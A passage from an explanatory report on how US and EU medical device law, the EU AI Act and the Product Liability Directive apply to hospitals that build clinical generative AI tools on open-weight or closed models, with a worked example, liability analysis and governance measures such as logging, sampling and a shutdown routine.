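The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but objects that they give manufacturers and reviewers no consistent way to place a product on them. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device. For now, developers have to work with the existing rules.

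### European device law and the hospital exemption

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A *notified body*, an independent organisation designated to check devices, must certify products in class IIa or higher. A tool that US hospitals can use without FDA review may therefore need a certificate in the EU.

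A hospital that makes a device for its own patients may avoid certification under Article 5(5). The device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must:

- keep the device within its own legal entity, and not make it on an industrial scale
- develop and use it under a suitable quality management system
- justify in writing that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance
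- document the design, intended purpose and performance, and publish a declaration
- review experience from clinical use and correct faults

National authorities can ask for more and can restrict particular kinds of device. The condition about equivalent products will become harder to meet as more companies get certificates, so a hospital with a good case today may lose it when a certified competitor appears. The hospital can't rely on lower cost alone, because the test concerns patients' needs.

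The exemption doesn't mention open weights, but they make its paperwork easier. A hospital with its own copy of a model can record the exact model file, the training examples and every test. With a closed API, it can document its own software and results but depends on the supplier for the rest. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would ease the conditions for in-house devices and the classification of some software. Until these changes become law, hospitals have to follow the current rules.

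### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies alongside medical device law. It distinguishes a system's *provider* from the *deployer* that uses it. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A hospital that builds its own assistant can be both.

A medical device that contains AI is a high-risk AI system under the Act if a notified body must assess it. Its provider must manage risks, document the data and the system, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. An in-house device under Article 5(5) doesn't need assessment by a notified body, so it appears to fall outside this category. AI systems for triaging emergency patients are on a separate high-risk list, whether or not they need certification.

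In 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to delay the Act's rules on AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and those for the separate list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Device law applies in the meantime, so the delay does not allow anyone to sell an uncertified diagnostic tool.

The Act's exemptions for open-source AI are narrower than people often say. One covers free and open-source systems but excludes high-risk ones, so using an open model does not exempt a certified diagnostic product. Another exempts developers of general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model, provided the weights are public and the licence allows free use, modification and distribution. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. This second exemption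 does not apply to the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

The Commission interprets the licence condition strictly in its guidelines of July 2025. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or limits the number of users, so Meta's 700-million-user clause would rule out Llama. A model under Apache 2.0 can qualify.

This exemption weakens Riedemann and colleagues' case. A closed supplier must by law give documentation to companies that build on its model, but the developer of a fully exempt open model has no such duty, so a manufacturer that chooses the open model may get little more than the weights. In practice, developers of good open models publish technical reports, though these are often vague about the training data.

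A hospital that fine-tunes a model could in principle become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The guidelines set an indicative threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the hospital can use one third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary model. A standard estimate of the computing for full training is:

calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

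Ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to make a hospital responsible for the general model. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a 12-billion-parameter model on 10,000 letters of 1,500 tokens each, in three passes. The training would process 45 million tokens and take about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations, roughly one ten-thousandth of the fallback threshold. LoRA would need somewhat fewer.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties for it. A hospital can make such a change by adding one instruction to the prompt, without training the model.

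### From summaries to treatment advice

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model to summarise its notes. Doctors like it, and a year later the hospital lets it suggest treatments.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and testing on old notes | Not yet a device in clinical use | Not yet a device in clinical use; far below the threshold for a new general-purpose model |
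| Summarising notes for doctors | Probably not a device if doctors can check the originals | Probably not a device if it only shortens the record; unclear if it selects findings to guide treatment |
| Listing treatment options with guideline sources | Possibly exempt under the four conditions | A device in class IIa or higher, needing a certificate or the in-house exemption |
| Choosing one of several reasonable drugs | Probably a device | A device, in class IIb or III if a wrong choice could cause serious harm |
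| Supplying the tool to another hospital | Needs FDA authorisation if it is a device and no exemption applies | The in-house exemption no longer applies |

The second step is less safe than it looks, because a summary that leaves out an allergy can lead to the wrong drug. The law classifies the tool by its purpose, but the hospital still needs to test for omissions even if no regulator requires it. American law is also unclear about software that a hospital makes only for its own use. The FDA does not require practitioners to register if they make devices solely for their own practice, but a large hospital group should get legal advice before relying on that exemption.

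The move to the third step can happen almost by accident, through a change in the request alone. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) gave 20 anonymised discharge letters for German cardiology patients to GPT-4o. Using the same model and website throughout, they first asked it to rewrite each letter in plain language, then to write personal lifestyle advice from it.

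Twelve physicians judged the rewritten letters harmless in 83% or 88% of ratings, depending on the prompt, and the advice harmless in 88% but personalised in only 70%. The two tasks look about equally safe on these figures, but advice about a patient's heart disease is much closer to being a medical device than a plain-language copy of a letter is. The advice would also fail the American condition that recommendations go to a professional, because it goes to the patient.

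If the hospital built the same tool on a closed API, the entries in the table would hardly change, but the work of keeping the tool approved would be different. The hospital would probably use prompts and retrieval, since fewer closed models now allow fine-tuning. It would need the supplier's agreement to the medical use, a contract for patient data, a fixed version of the model and enough notice to test a replacement. At the last two steps, a forced change of model could require a new FDA submission or a notified body's approval.

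With open weights, the hospital would avoid that forced change. A closed model may well be easier for summaries, where changing the model requires a round of testing by the hospital. For treatment advice that needs approval, an open model has a real advantage, provided it is accurate enough and the hospital has the staff.

### Who is liable for an error

Suppose the tool recommends a drug that the patient's record rules out, the doctor prescribes it and the patient is harmed. The doctor may be liable for negligence if a careful colleague would have noticed the problem. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and may also be at fault if it introduced the tool without proper testing or ignored earlier complaints. A company that sold the tool may be liable for a defective product. The model's developer is further removed from the patient and harder to sue, particularly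 if somebody else changed the model's weights or its purpose. Courts have decided few cases of this kind, so much of this is predicted from older law.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured patient can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

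The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a company builds a model supplied this way into a product, a patient harmed by the product can claim from the company but not from the model's developer. A supplier that sells access to a closed model as a component may be liable alongside the product's manufacturer. A manufacturer that uses an open model may therefore have nobody to share the cost of compensation.

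A hospital could also count as a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes organisations that develop a product for their own use. Contract terms cannot remove the patient's claim, but they can determine who ultimately pays, which is why Google's indemnity matters. A hospital that buys a finished product can ask the seller to cover claims arising from defects. A hospital that downloads a model and builds the tool itself has no such seller, so it should check whether its insurance covers the software.

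### Approval, logs, monitoring and a way to stop

McGuireWoods, an American law firm, says that organisations deploying clinical AI must address limits on use, human review and safety monitoring, among other matters. These three apply regardless of who holds the model's weights.

Approval should cover a specific use, because both the law and the risks depend on how the tool is used. For each tool, the hospital can keep a register of the purpose, users, model version, prompts, test results and a named clinician responsible for it. Any change to the purpose or the prompt goes back to the group that approved the tool. In the example above, someone should notice at this review that a summarising tool has started to recommend drugs.

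Logs have to be detailed enough to reconstruct an error. They should link each answer to the model version, the prompt and the documents the model received, and record whether the doctor accepted it. Privacy rules, however, can limit how long this information is kept. Bonn's data protection officer set a 30-day limit on chat histories, whereas the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A hospital could keep a technical record for six months and delete the full conversation sooner, but an investigation that started after the deletion would have to rely on the patient's record.

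Hospitals need to check a random sample of answers regularly, because staff may rate very few of them. At Saint-Luc, staff rated fewer than 1%. If 1% of answers contain a serious error, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and a reviewer who checks 300 has a 95% chance. The hospital should also rerun a fixed test set after every software update if the model is local, and regularly if it is closed, to catch changes on the supplier's side. When a device may have caused a death, American hospitals must report the death to the FDA and, if known, the manufacturer within ten working days, so staff need to know which of their tools are devices.

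Someone on duty, day or night, must be able to switch the tool off without waiting for a committee or the supplier. Staff can do this by stopping the program on a local server or, with a closed service, by blocking the hospital's access key. Doctors then need a practised routine for working without the tool, and somebody has to find the patients whose care relied on the faulty answers.
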